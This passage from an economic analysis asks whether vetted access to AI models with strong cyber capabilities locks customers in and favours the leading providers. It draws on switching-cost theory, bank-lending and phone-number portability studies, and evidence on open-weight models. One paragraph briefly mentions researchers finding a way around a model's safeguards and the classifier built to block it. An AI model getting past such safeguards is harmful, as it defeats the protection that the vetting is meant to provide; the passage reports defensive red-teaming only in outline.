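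Refusing everyone access would waste the short buffer before other developers catch up. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt note in *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* that OpenAI released a model close to Mythos's level within weeks of the Mythos announcement. A hospital that no provider had allowed to use such a model would then face attackers who had one.

The same writers make the best objection, that the companies' programmes reach few of the defenders who need them. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt find federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure less involved than big technology firms. Ee and Kraprayoon worry about hospitals, utilities and port authorities, which spend too little on security and compete with banks for staff. Security vendors have little reason to build for such a small and fragmented group of buyers. Cost is another barrier, since Mythos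 is roughly 25 times as expensive to run as smaller models. Ee and Kraprayoon also concede that managed access divides organisations into those with access and those without, and makes a developer's claims about its model hard to verify.

All this weakens the claim that vetting greatly widens access, but it does not show that vetting helps the leading providers, because vetting is not the obstacle for these organisations. A water utility with no security staff, for example, could pass every check and still have nobody to use the model.

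The remedies could help the leaders more than the vetting does. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) commits $1 billion in subsidised access, training, technical support and partnerships for defenders of essential services. A hospital that learns to use Daybreak at OpenAI's expense will probably remain a customer after the subsidy ends, and few smaller providers could match the offer. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt want the US government to negotiate access agreements with frontier developers on behalf of agencies, contractors and others. That would bring those developers some very large customers, although the proposal also includes cheaper models.

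### How many customers need vetting

A company that uses ChatGPT to draft contracts or build a stock-control system doesn't go through vetting, so vetting doesn't make it harder for that company to switch providers. In its April statement, OpenAI describes this arrangement as broad access to general models with tighter control of riskier capabilities. If only penetration testers, virologists and a few other groups are vetted, a provider could lock in all of them and most of the market would still be open to competitors.

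The group may not be that small. OpenAI reported thousands of vetted users in April, but Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations and people were likely to need the strongest cyber capabilities, a number similar in scale to its whole business customer base. Many of them could buy a finished security product instead of applying for vetting themselves.

Security work is also part of ordinary programming, since developers routinely check their own code for flaws. OpenAI already reserves reduced refusals on its newest general models for customers with Daybreak Red. If providers tighten default access each time models improve, more everyday work will require vetting.

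The number of vetted users may also understate their commercial importance. A bank whose security team has been approved might buy the rest of its AI from the same provider, to keep to one contract and one legal review. The share of each company's revenue that comes from customers with vetted access would be a better measure, but there seems to be no public figure for it.

### Rival programmes

Anthropic had Mythos's level of capability to itself for about three weeks. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) describes the results for GPT-5.5 that Britain's AI Security Institute reported at the end of April. GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in 2 of 10 runs, and Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10. No earlier model had finished it. A difference of one run in ten is almost no evidence of which model was better. Microsoft has since launched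 its own security model, MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*.

The companies have also competed on whom they admit. In June, Ee and Kraprayoon contrasted Anthropic's small cohort with OpenAI's broader distribution, and by October Anthropic had opened its lowest tier to individuals. OpenAI's looser policy may have prompted this. But Anthropic had promised wider release from the start, so it might have done so without a rival.

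Some customers did not have to choose between providers. Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks were on the launch list for Anthropic's Glasswing on 7 April and on OpenAI's list of participants nine days later. All five have large legal and security departments, so they are weak evidence about whether a forty-person testing firm could join both programmes.

A dispute this autumn suggests that vetted customers have some leverage after they join. OpenAI told members that it would use data from Daybreak Blue sessions on personal accounts "to improve our models", even if they had opted out of sharing. Users objected that OpenAI could train models on their work and then compete with their businesses. CyberScoop reported that by 5 November the company was saying that members could still opt out of training and that it would use the data only to prevent abuse. OpenAI called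 this a clarification. It may have responded quickly because it feared losing customers to Anthropic, or because of the bad publicity.

Rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic is good evidence that customers have two providers to choose from, but it has no bearing on whether smaller providers are shut out. If either company rejects an applicant for insufficient paperwork, the other may well do so for the same reason.

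### Open-weight models

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. This removes several of the burdens of vetting. As AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes, users can host such a model privately, so no data returns to the developer, and nobody can change or withdraw it. A firm running one in June would still have had its model when Anthropic switched off Mythos 5.

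Open-weight models can also be much cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $15.17 a task for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model that performed similarly on AISI's narrower tests. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and its open-weight counterpart, DeepSeek V4-Pro, cost $0.28.

The usual reply is that open models lag behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the open model's score on a general index. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December the gap was 93 days, because no better open model had appeared. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

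In the summer, the gap in hacking ability was wide enough that a penetration tester would have noticed it. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested the earlier Kimi K3, and CAISI (2026) published the results in July. Given 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, Kimi K3 never produced an exploit that let an attacker run any code they liked. The best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. On the 32-step network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5.

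AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi matched Mythos 5 on three simulated networks with stronger defences, the first open-weight model to do so. Anthropic began offering that level of skill to vetted customers when it released Mythos 5 in June. Moonshot published Kimi's weights in November, so about five months later anyone could download a comparable model. This is the best evidence that vetting gives the leaders only a temporary advantage. But the advantage renews itself, because Anthropic already has stronger models than Mythos 5, and a customer that always needs the latest model will always need approval.

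*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot also removed cyberattack material from the model's training to limit misuse. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%, so the cuts doubled the failure rate. The released model is still far more capable than its predecessor, Kimi K3, which solved 33.3%. By Moonshot's count, the rival DeepSeek V4.1-Flash solved 85.7%, so the cuts did little to reduce the hacking ability available to the public.

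They do show how open-weight models could become a weaker alternative to providers that vet. A provider that vets can give the full capability to a hospital's security team and withhold it from a stranger. Moonshot published one set of weights for everybody, so a defender with excellent credentials gets the same 81% as a criminal. A skilled team could perhaps train some of the missing ability back in, though that would cost money. If other open-weight developers remove more capability, customers who want all of it will have to return to the providers that vet.

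Open-weight models are a worse substitute in security than elsewhere, because much of what a defender pays for is getting a capability before attackers do. A bank that uses the best open model gets it on the same day as its attackers. Open models can also be hard to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and at one byte each the weights alone would fill 2.8 terabytes of memory, so most firms would have to rent it from a hosting company. Its developer, Moonshot, also released it under a restrictive licence.

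Politics could close the route altogether. Constantin notes that in July the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips, and some American firms will avoid Chinese models for such reasons. Their realistic alternative is Amazon Ergo, which is about three months further behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Washington has debated a ban on open weights and decided against it. The argument for a ban is that no lab can enforce a guardrail once people have downloaded the weights, as The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* points out.

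### The facts in dispute

The two cases part on these questions:

- What would providers do with a dangerous capability if they could not vet? If they would release it to everyone, vetting shrinks the market. If they would withhold it, vetting creates customers who would otherwise have had nothing.
- What share of spending, as opposed to users, depends on vetted access, and is it growing as general models improve?
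- How long does a second approval take a customer that already has one, and how many customers below the size of Cisco hold both?
- Do refusals fall mostly on small or unfamiliar applicants whose larger competitors get in?
- What does it cost a small provider to run checks and monitoring, and could it buy them from someone else?
- Will open-weight models stay within about half a year of the best closed ones on hacking, and will their developers keep releasing them with most of that skill intact?
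- Do AI companies with fewer rivals take less care over safety?

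## How much vetting adds to the cost of changing provider

A testing firm that already has Anthropic's approval and wants OpenAI's must spend staff time, pay legal fees and wait for a decision. Economists have studied costs of this kind since the 1980s, mostly in markets for phone calls, groceries and bank loans. They broadly agree that such costs stop some customers from changing provider, but disagree about whether those customers end up paying more.

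### Discounts first, higher prices later

The standard theory grew out of Paul Klemperer's work in the 1980s. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) sets out its simplest version, with two identical firms, one customer and two periods. Serving the customer costs a firm c₁ in the first period and c₂ in the second. Once the customer has bought from one firm, it must pay s to switch to the other. Neither firm can commit to a second-period price in the first period.

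It is easiest to start from the end. In the second period the rival will go no lower than its cost, c₂, and the customer would have to pay s on top of that to move. The current supplier can therefore charge just under c₂ + s and keep the customer, for a profit of about s. Both firms know this in the first period, so each is willing to lose up to s to win the customer, and competition drives them to do it:

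- First-period price: c₁ − s
- Second-period price: c₂ + s
- Total: c₁ + c₂

The customer would have paid the same total if changing provider were free. This is true whether or not the customer expects the price increase, because the firms have already competed away the profit.

That result depends on assumptions that may not hold. If the customer can choose how much to buy, it buys too much at the low initial price and too little at the high later one. A firm may be unable to offer a large enough discount, since a very low price also attracts people who will leave when it ends. It may spend the expected profit on marketing, which doesn't benefit the customer. A supplier can also give a locked-in customer worse service at the same price, which is hard to prevent by contract.

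The credits and subsidies that came with Glasswing and Daybreak look like first-period discounts, though both companies also had safety reasons to offer them. There is less sign in list prices of a second period, in which providers charge locked-in customers more. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) covers usage on Microsoft's Azure cloud and on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use hundreds of models through one connection. Most closed models never changed price after launch. Weighted by use, closed models changed price in 0.9% of the weeks observed, against 10.5% for open ones. If providers do exploit vetted customers later, they will probably do so through usage limits, slower service or less favourable data terms.

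A list price also applies to both old and new customers, so a provider cannot discount to one group while overcharging the other. It has to choose between a high price, which earns more from customers who are already locked in, and a low one, which attracts customers who will be locked in later. Farrell and Klemperer think providers usually choose the high price. A firm with many locked-in customers has little reason to compete for new ones, which lets its smaller rivals charge more too. Buyers also respond less to a discount they expect to disappear.

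Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2006), in *Do Switching Costs Make Markets Less Competitive?*, reached a different answer by letting customers leave sometimes, whereas an influential earlier model had assumed that nobody ever switches. In their model, average prices fall at first as switching costs rise, and exceed their starting level only when those costs become large. In their basic simulation, the average price was still below its starting level when a customer had a 77% chance of staying. Prices fall at first because firms look ahead. When the simulated firms considered only current profit, prices rose at every level of switching cost.

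They then estimated that switching costs for shoppers buying orange juice and margarine were 15% to 60% of the purchase price. In simulations, prices were lower with those costs than without them, and stayed lower when the costs were several times larger. Vetted customers sometimes leave or add a second provider, so this model seems closer to their situation than one in which nobody switches.

The harm from switching costs also depends on the number and relative size of the sellers. Fabra and Garcia, in *Dynamic Price Competition with Switching Costs*, conclude that switching costs should worry policymakers only in concentrated markets. In their model, switching costs do harm when one firm is much bigger than the other, but make competition fiercer as the two become more equal. Few companies sell vetted cyber access, which is a reason for concern, but OpenAI and Anthropic are much closer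 in size than a dominant firm and a small rival.

### A testing firm and a lone researcher

There are no published figures for how large s is when the cost is vetting, so every number in this example is invented. A testing firm spends $200,000 a year on AI from one provider. Applying to a second costs it $10,000, made up of $6,000 in staff time and $4,000 for a lawyer to read the terms. A lone security researcher spends $2,400 a year. Applying to a second provider costs the researcher $360, made up of six hours, which the researcher values at $50 each, and a $60 security key.

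| | Testing firm | Lone researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Annual spending on AI | $200,000 | $2,400 |
| Cost of a second approval | $10,000 | $360 |
| As a share of one year's spending | 5% | 15% |
| As a share of three years' spending | 1.7% | 5% |
| As a share of the first year's spending with the new provider, if only a tenth of the work moves | 50% | 150% |

The researcher's burden is proportionally three times the firm's because much of the work in an application is the same for small and large applicants. For a one-year move to be worthwhile, the new provider must be at least 5% cheaper for the firm and 15% cheaper for the researcher, or better by an equivalent value.

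If each period in the two-period model lasts a year and the service costs $200,000 a year to supply, the firm would pay $190,000 in the first year and $210,000 in the second. That probably overstates the provider's power, because the model ends after two years, leaving a rival no later years in which to recover the cost of winning the firm over. Dubé and colleagues solve a version with identical products and no final period. In that version, the current supplier can charge at most (1 − β) × s above cost in each period, where s is the switching cost and β is the value today of a dollar earned one period later. With β at 0.9 and s at $10,000, the premium is $1,000 a year, or 0.5% of the firm's spending. If the supplier charged more, a rival could cover the $10,000 itself and earn it back over the following years.

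Only the last row of the table favours large providers. Farrell and Klemperer describe "shopping costs", the costs of buying different things from different suppliers, and argue that these make it hard for a company with a single product to enter a market. Suppose a small AI company offers only an excellent tool for reverse engineering. The testing firm would spend $10,000 getting approved and then send it perhaps $20,000 of work a year. Getting approved by a large provider that could take over all the firm's work would cost the same $10,000, but that provider would receive ten times the business.

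A customer with no approvals has to go through vetting whichever provider it chooses, so vetting doesn't favour one provider over another unless one of them asks for much less. Vetting helps a provider keep the customers it has already approved. That advantage is limited while the programmes are young and most potential applicants have yet to join one, and it grows as more of the market signs up.

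### One payment or many

Farrell and Klemperer distinguish two kinds of switching cost. A customer incurs a learning cost only the first time it uses a supplier, like the effort of getting used to new software. It incurs a transactional cost every time it switches, like the charge for returning one rented machine and hiring another.

Vetting is mostly a learning cost, which a customer pays only the first time it uses a provider. Once the testing firm holds both approvals, it can change its main provider four times in three years and still have paid $10,000 in total. If every move required a new application, the same four changes would cost $40,000. Farrell and Klemperer point out that learning costs can even increase competition later, because customers that have tried both suppliers can move freely between them.

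This is true only while the approval remains valid. A customer has to pay part of the one-off cost again if it misses a deadline, such as OpenAI's for security keys, or wants a stronger model that needs its own approval, such as GPT-6 Cyber. If both companies demanded a full application every year, the firm would pay $10,000 annually to keep a second provider that it might barely use, and it would probably let one approval lapse.

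Unlike the paperwork, a three-week wait for approval normally adds little to the cost of changing provider, because a firm can keep using its first provider while the second considers its application. The wait becomes expensive when the first provider suddenly withdraws access, as Anthropic did in June. Firms are therefore better off getting a second approval before they need it, but small firms with tight budgets are the least likely to do so.

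### What the second provider cannot see

Over two years, a provider sees a testing firm write hundreds of exploits, perhaps queries a few of them, and finds each time that a client had authorised the work. When the firm applies to a second provider, that provider sees only a registration number and some documents. Economists call the resulting disadvantage informational lock-in, and have studied it most closely in bank lending.

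The theory goes back to papers by Steven Sharpe in 1990 and Raghuram Rajan in 1992. *Banking on deposit relationships* (Cao, Garcia and Huylebroek, 2024) summarises the mechanism. A bank that lends to a company learns how reliable the company is, and other banks do not. If an outside bank offers a low rate to everyone, the current bank matches it for its good borrowers and lets the bad ones go. The outside bank wins mostly bad borrowers, a problem known as the winner's curse, so it bids cautiously. The current bank can then overcharge its good borrowers.

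The same thing could happen with AI access. In another invented example, a provider has 1,000 approved customers, of whom 20 misuse the model. It catches and removes 15 of them. In the same year, 49 of the 980 honest customers, or 5%, leave for a better price. All 64 apply to a second provider, which cannot tell the two groups apart. Only 2% of the first provider's customers misused the model, but 23% of these applicants did. The second provider therefore has good reason to be slow and suspicious with all of them, including the 49 honest customers.

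There is good evidence in lending of something like the two-period model's pattern, a bargain followed by an increase. Ioannidou and Ongena (2010), in *Time for a change*, followed companies in Bolivia that changed banks between 1999 and 2003. The new banks charged significantly less than the companies' existing banks did for comparable loans, cut the rate further for a while, and then raised it sharply. An earlier draft of the paper gives the initial discount as more than 0.8 percentage points and the further cut as 0.35 points within a year and a half.

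In *Sorry, We're Closed*, Bonfim, Nogueira and Ongena (2020) found that companies that chose to change banks got a discount of 0.63 percentage points. Companies that had to move in a hurry because their bank had closed its nearby branches got no discount, even though their loans' default rate was one percentage point lower. The new banks may have been unable to recognise these safer borrowers, or the borrowers may have had no time to shop around. An AI customer that applies elsewhere the week after losing access would be in much the same position.

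Vetting is only partly like lending. A bank that is unsure about a borrower can charge a higher rate, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic charge a listed price and respond to doubts about a customer by refusing, delaying or offering a lower tier. It is also unclear whether a good record helps a customer much, even with the provider that holds it. Under its published rules, Anthropic asks applicants to the higher tiers for documents and does not promise long-standing customers quicker review. If staff ignore the record, customers lose nothing by giving it up when they change provider.

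Customers can also make themselves known to a second provider in advance. Cao and colleagues use records of every Norwegian company's deposits and loans to show that firms can reduce outside banks' disadvantage, which in practice means having a relationship with a bank before asking it for a loan. A security firm could do the same by using a second provider's ordinary models for a year or taking the lowest tier first. It would also still be a customer of the first provider, so the second would have less reason to suspect that another provider had thrown it out.

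### When phone numbers became portable

Regulators have several times removed a switching cost from a whole market by letting customers keep their phone number when they change company. These reforms provide some of the clearest evidence of how switching costs affect prices.

Viard's *Do switching costs make markets more or less competitive?* studies American toll-free (800) numbers, which businesses print on catalogues and stationery. Until 1 May 1993, a business that changed carrier had to change its number, but after that date it could keep it. Carriers could not legally charge old and new customers different prices, so they had to choose between a high price that exploited captive customers and a low price that attracted new ones.

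Viard examined 219 contracts that AT&T wrote or revised between 1990 and 1994 for large business customers. The contracts without toll-free service served as a comparison, because customers could always switch providers for their other services. After portability, prices fell by 7.8% on the contracts with toll-free service and did not change significantly on the rest. Toll-free calls made up about 31% of the average contract, so the implied drop for those calls was roughly 14%. Separate price data for AT&T and its rival MCI pointed to a similar fall. Part of the reduction came after regulators had decided on the reform but before it took effect.

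Toll-free minutes grew almost ninefold between 1985 and 1999, which should have encouraged carriers to cut prices for new customers, but lock-in still kept prices up. This is strong evidence against the idea that switching costs are harmless in a growing market.

According to *The economic impact of wireless number portability*, American mobile prices also fell after customers gained the right to keep their numbers. Prices fell by 0.97% for the smallest plans, 4.84% for medium plans and 6.81% for the largest. Lyons (2018) compared countries and found that mobile portability lowers average prices when switching is rapid. If the same holds for AI, the time a provider takes to review an application could matter as much as the forms the customer has to fill in.

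In both American studies the biggest customers gained most. Viard found the same pattern within AT&T's contracts, where margins fell by a further 2.4% for each doubling of contract size. Vetting seems likely to burden small customers more, at least in its paperwork, because a large firm spreads the application over more spending. The 14% figure doesn't carry over to vetting either. Changing a widely advertised number was a heavy burden that a business faced at every move, and it affected every toll-free customer. Vetting is lighter, mostly happens once per provider, and affects only customers that need restricted abilities.

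### Whether AI customers move

AI customers as a whole seem quite willing to try new models and providers. Demirer and colleagues found that the leading model on OpenRouter usually held first place for only a few months in 2025. The ten most-used models in December carried about 60% of the traffic, and none of them had existed in February. Traffic also shifted between companies. Anthropic had half of it early in the year, Google passed 40% by the middle, and xAI took a large share from both after releasing a cheap coding model in August.

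OpenRouter is where one would expect users to change provider. Most of them are developers, nearly half the traffic is programming, and changing model takes little more than changing a name in the code. Even there, much of the switching was between models from the same company. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, usage of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as usage of the new model rose, and usage of other companies' models barely changed.

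Businesses in the Azure data are much more settled. The share using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025. But most of those using at least two in June 2025 put over 90% of their usage on one of them. Demirer and colleagues take this to mean that firms were experimenting with the second model rather than relying on both.

That finding is limited evidence about providers because it counts models, and nearly all the popular models on Azure at the time came from OpenAI. A firm using two OpenAI models counts as multi-homing, while a firm that used OpenAI through Azure and Claude through Amazon would appear to use only OpenAI. A firm with a 90% share on one model may also still have a real alternative. A testing firm approved by two providers can threaten to leave even if it sends nearly all its work to one of them, and the possibility of its leaving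 puts pressure on that provider.

More recent figures suggest that businesses add providers more often than they replace them. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) cites survey data in which 11% of enterprise teams changed model provider over a year, while 66% upgraded to a newer model from a company they already used. Yet over roughly the same period, Anthropic's share of business spending on language models rose from 12% in 2023 to 40% in 2025, while OpenAI's fell from 50% to 27%. This could happen if most firms kept their old supplier but spent a growing share of their budget on a new one. Average spending per enterprise also rose from about $4.5 million to $7 million in two years.

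This matters because a customer has to go through vetting again when it adds a provider. If firms often add providers but rarely leave one outright, the second application hinders the main way business moves between AI companies.

Individuals spread their use more widely. In a small survey reported in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), 170 active users of chat assistants used an average of 2.83 services each, and only 17.6% used just one. However, a chat account takes a minute to open and an identity check with a hardware key takes longer, so these figures are a fair guide only to what people do when almost nothing stops them from adding another service.

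Some customers stay with a product even when switching is easy. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, found that developers on OpenRouter kept using Claude 3.7 Sonnet at $3 per million input tokens when Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored higher on a standard coding test (72.9% against Claude's 60.4%). They may have valued qualities that the test missed, or their coding tools may have worked better with Claude. Lisk (2026), in *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, a student paper using data up to February 2026, estimated that a 10% price rise reduces a product's usage by about 8%. That is a modest response for a marketplace where switching is technically easy, although the estimate rises to 11% under a different assumption about market size.

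Lisk's firmer result is relevant to whether users would switch to open-weight models to avoid vetting. When a product's price changed, users moved about fifteen times more readily between closed models, or between open ones, than from one kind to the other. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites data from 2025 in which closed models carried about 80% of OpenRouter's traffic at $1.86 per million tokens, while open models reached about 90% of their performance at $0.23. Either the remaining 10% of performance is worth a great deal to these users, or something else keeps them on closed models. In both cases, a security firm is unlikely to switch to an open model just to avoid filling in a vetting form, but it might well switch if a provider refused it access.

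### Memory, tools and stored context

For most customers, vetting is probably one of the smaller obstacles to changing provider.

Agents, which are AI systems that work through long tasks in many steps, build up a history that they must send back to the model at each step. Providers keep a processed copy of this text, called a cache, and charge far less for text that is already in it. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) compared the cost of sending identical histories to a DeepSeek model that had them cached and to a Qwen model that did not. For a history of 200,000 tokens, the first request to the Qwen model cost about 26 times as much as the cached request to DeepSeek, but 44% less than DeepSeek charged for the same text without a cache. A customer who switches loses the old provider's cache discount but starts getting one from the new provider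 with the next request.

Losing the cache costs little. Suppose a cached request costs one cent. The first request to another provider would then cost about 26 cents, and the testing firm would have to move 40,000 such conversations at once for the extra cost to match that of its $10,000 application.

A model's hidden reasoning is harder to replace. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google give developers the model's working notes only in encrypted form, so developers can send them back to the same company but cannot read them or pass them to another. *How Frontier Labs Are Building Subtle Developer Lock-In*, by Mozilla's AI company, describes this and cites an OpenAI test in which keeping the notes between steps, and compressing long histories automatically, raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a reasoning benchmark from 13.3% to 38.3%. A firm that changed provider halfway through a long investigation could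 hand over a plain-text summary of its conclusions, but would lose the notes behind them. Mozilla's company is building a rival product that lets developers hold this information themselves, so it has an interest in making the problem look serious, though the encryption itself is not in dispute.

Stored memory and tools also make it harder to change provider. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) says that shared standards such as the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to outside tools, make changing easier. Memory services and searchable document stores hosted by the provider make it harder, because the customer has to export and rebuild them. Changing provider can become harder even while prices fall.

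| What holds the customer | What it loses by moving | When it pays |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Staff time, legal fees, weeks of waiting | Once per provider, and again if approval lapses |
| Cached history | The discount on text already processed | Once per conversation |
| Hidden reasoning | The model's notes on unfinished work | Once per unfinished task |
| Hosted memory and documents | The cost of exporting and rebuilding them | At each move, and more as they grow |
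| Provider's own tools | Code written to work with them | Mostly once per provider |

The costs in the last four rows could easily total more than $10,000 for a firm with a large agent system. Vetting could be most of the cost for the lone researcher, who may have no hosted memory and little custom code.

Software is also lowering some of the technical barriers to switching. Besanson notes that companies increasingly put a routing layer between their own systems and the AI models, so they can send a request to a different provider without rewriting anything. But the new provider's model will still refuse a request for an exploit if the firm has no approval there. As the technical costs of switching fall, vetting will make up a larger share of the total for customers who need restricted abilities, even if the vetting itself gets no harder.

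### A cost nobody has measured

No published study appears to have measured how vetting affects how often customers change or add providers. The evidence above comes from phone companies, banks, supermarkets and AI customers who mostly never faced a check. It suggests that vetting adds a modest burden for established firms and a heavier one for individuals and for small providers selling one specialised product. The burden looks serious mainly when approval lapses or access disappears without warning.

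Someone with the right data could test this the way Viard tested portability, because the rules changed on known dates and affected only some customers. A company that processes payments for both OpenAI and Anthropic could compare individual security researchers with ordinary programmers before and after the October deadline for hardware keys, to see whether fewer researchers kept paying both providers. As a simpler start, each provider could ask applicants whether they already hold approval elsewhere, then publish the share who do, how long reviews took, and how many applicants gave up partway through.

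## Whether the cost of vetting favours large providers

Vetting also costs the provider money, and if the cost per customer is too high for small providers, only the leading ones will offer the restricted capabilities.

### A $35 customer and a $1,505 customer

Providers pay some vetting costs for each applicant, such as the fee an identity-checking company charges to examine a passport. The rest are mostly fixed: lawyers to draft the terms, systems to monitor approved accounts for misuse, and staff to write the rules, judge difficult applications and hear appeals.

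Providers do not publish what they spend, so these figures are invented. Suppose the fixed costs come to $3 million a year, one check costs $5, and a provider checks each customer once a year. With n customers, each one costs $3,000,000 ÷ n + $5:

- 100,000 customers: $30 + $5 = $35 each
- 2,000 customers: $1,500 + $5 = $1,505 each

The small provider spends 43 times as much on vetting per customer as the large one. How much this matters depends on how much each customer spends. The testing firm in the earlier example spends $200,000 a year on AI, so $1,505 is less than 1% of its bill, and a small provider could absorb it. The lone researcher spends $2,400. Vetting would take 63% of that at the small provider, before any computing costs, and 1.5% at the large one. A small provider with these costs could still compete for firms, but it would have to leave individuals to the leading providers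 or charge them much more.

The gap narrows when a provider can turn a fixed cost into a charge per customer, usually by buying the service from a company with many clients. Say the outside company charges what the large provider would spend on doing the work itself, which is $10 a customer for every $1 million of fixed cost it takes over:

| Fixed cost bought in | Fixed cost left | Price of a check | Large provider, per customer | Small provider, per customer |
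|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3 million | $5 | $35 | $1,505 |
| $1 million | $2 million | $15 | $35 | $1,015 |
| $2 million | $1 million | $25 | $35 | $525 |
| All of it | None | $35 | $35 | $35 |

Outsourcing saves the small provider hundreds of dollars per customer and saves the large provider nothing. But even after outsourcing two thirds of the fixed work, the small provider pays 15 times as much per customer as the large one, so its disadvantage depends heavily on how much of the work it must do itself.

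The example probably overstates the large provider's advantage, because some of the supposedly fixed costs grow with demand. Anthropic's delays in reviewing Red Team applications suggest that more applicants require more reviewers. A provider with a fiftieth of the applications could manage with a much smaller team.

### What a provider can buy in

Identity checks are the easiest part of vetting to buy. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports that Anthropic uses Persona, which also checks applicants for OpenAI. Under a policy that took effect on 8 July, Anthropic may ask users whose accounts it has flagged but not banned for a selfie and a scan of a passport or driving licence, so that they can appeal. A provider can therefore buy part of an appeals process too. A start-up could sign up with Persona and confirm applicants' identities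 as well as the leading providers do.

A small provider would have to judge for itself whether an applicant's stated purpose is believable, and notice when an approved customer starts to misuse the model. An outside company could sell it monitoring software, but that company would probably have to see the customers' prompts. Security firms that already object to the provider storing their prompts are unlikely to want a second company reading them.

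The launch of Fable 5 gives some idea of how much work stays in-house. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the model's safeguards in the month before launch by moving staff from other teams, an option that a company of thirty people does not have. Anthropic, government bodies and private testers then spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards. When Amazon researchers still found a way around them, Anthropic trained a new classifier in about two weeks that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic is also creating a team to monitor, around the clock, the channels for reporting jailbreaks (ways of tricking a model past its safeguards).

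Much of this work protects the version of the model that anyone can use, so not all of it is a cost of vetting. A small provider that sold only to checked customers could rely on a weaker classifier, since it would know who its users were. For such a company, vetting may be the cheaper way to offer a dangerous capability. It would still have to monitor its customers, because criminals can steal an approved customer's login.

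A common standard could cut costs for small providers or add to them. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners to draft one for jailbreaks, and has invited other developers to join. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. A small provider could adopt a published scale instead of inventing its own. But Anthropic also proposes to begin countermeasures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the worst kind. If governments come to expect that of every provider, all of them will need engineers on call at weekends, which the companies drafting the standard can afford more easily than small providers can.

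### Europe's privacy law and the web's suppliers

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) put a compliance burden on thousands of digital companies at once when it took effect on 25 May 2018. It limits what they can do with personal data, and fines can reach 4% of a company's global revenue. Researchers have used it to study whether such burdens favour large firms.

Websites commonly run code from outside vendors that sell advertising space, count visitors or host video, and a site that passes visitors' data to a vendor takes on some legal risk. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites during 2018, as if from France, and recorded the vendors each one used. Within a week of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation taking effect, the average number of vendors per site fell from 14.5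 to 12.4.

The sites mostly kept the large vendors. Of those that had used both Google's advertising service and a competitor's and then dropped one, 98.9% kept Google's. Johnson and colleagues measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of firms' market shares, which reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. The index rose by 17% for all vendors, from 146 to 171, and by 25% in advertising, the category that regulators had criticised most. When Johnson and colleagues excluded Google and Facebook, the index fell.

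The overall rise had nearly disappeared by the end of 2018, 27 weeks after the law took effect. The index for all vendors was then only 0.6% above its starting level, though advertising was still 6.3% more concentrated than before. Regulators fined nobody in this industry until December 2020, so websites may have learned that they could go back to their old habits. Prompt fines might have made the effect last longer. Johnson and colleagues also warn against reading too much into the later figures, because the number of vendors per site had been growing before the law and the study had no unaffected group of sites for comparison.

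The market leaders, Facebook and Google, also lost ground. One week after the law took effect, Facebook's code ran on 45.0% of the sites, down from 49.8%. Both companies still had a larger share of a smaller market, which helps them against their rivals.

The study measures what small vendors' customers did, and does not show that compliance costs drove those vendors out of business. Concentration rose by the same 25 points on websites with and without tools for asking visitors' consent, so visitors' choices do not explain the rise. The websites themselves preferred vendors that they knew or trusted to keep them out of trouble.

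That preference doesn't carry over well to voluntary vetting, because a website had to worry about what its vendors did with data, whereas an AI provider worries about what its customers do with the model. A testing firm gains no legal protection from buying access from the provider with the strictest checks, and would presumably choose the one that asked least of it.

The market for compliance services is a closer parallel. Websites' use of privacy-compliance vendors more than doubled by the end of 2018, though from a tiny base, so the law created a supply of outside help. But the concentration index for those vendors rose from 3,825 to 5,985. If identity checking for AI became as concentrated, small providers would buy from one or two companies with little reason to give them a good price. Persona already has both OpenAI and Anthropic as clients.

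### The apps that never appeared

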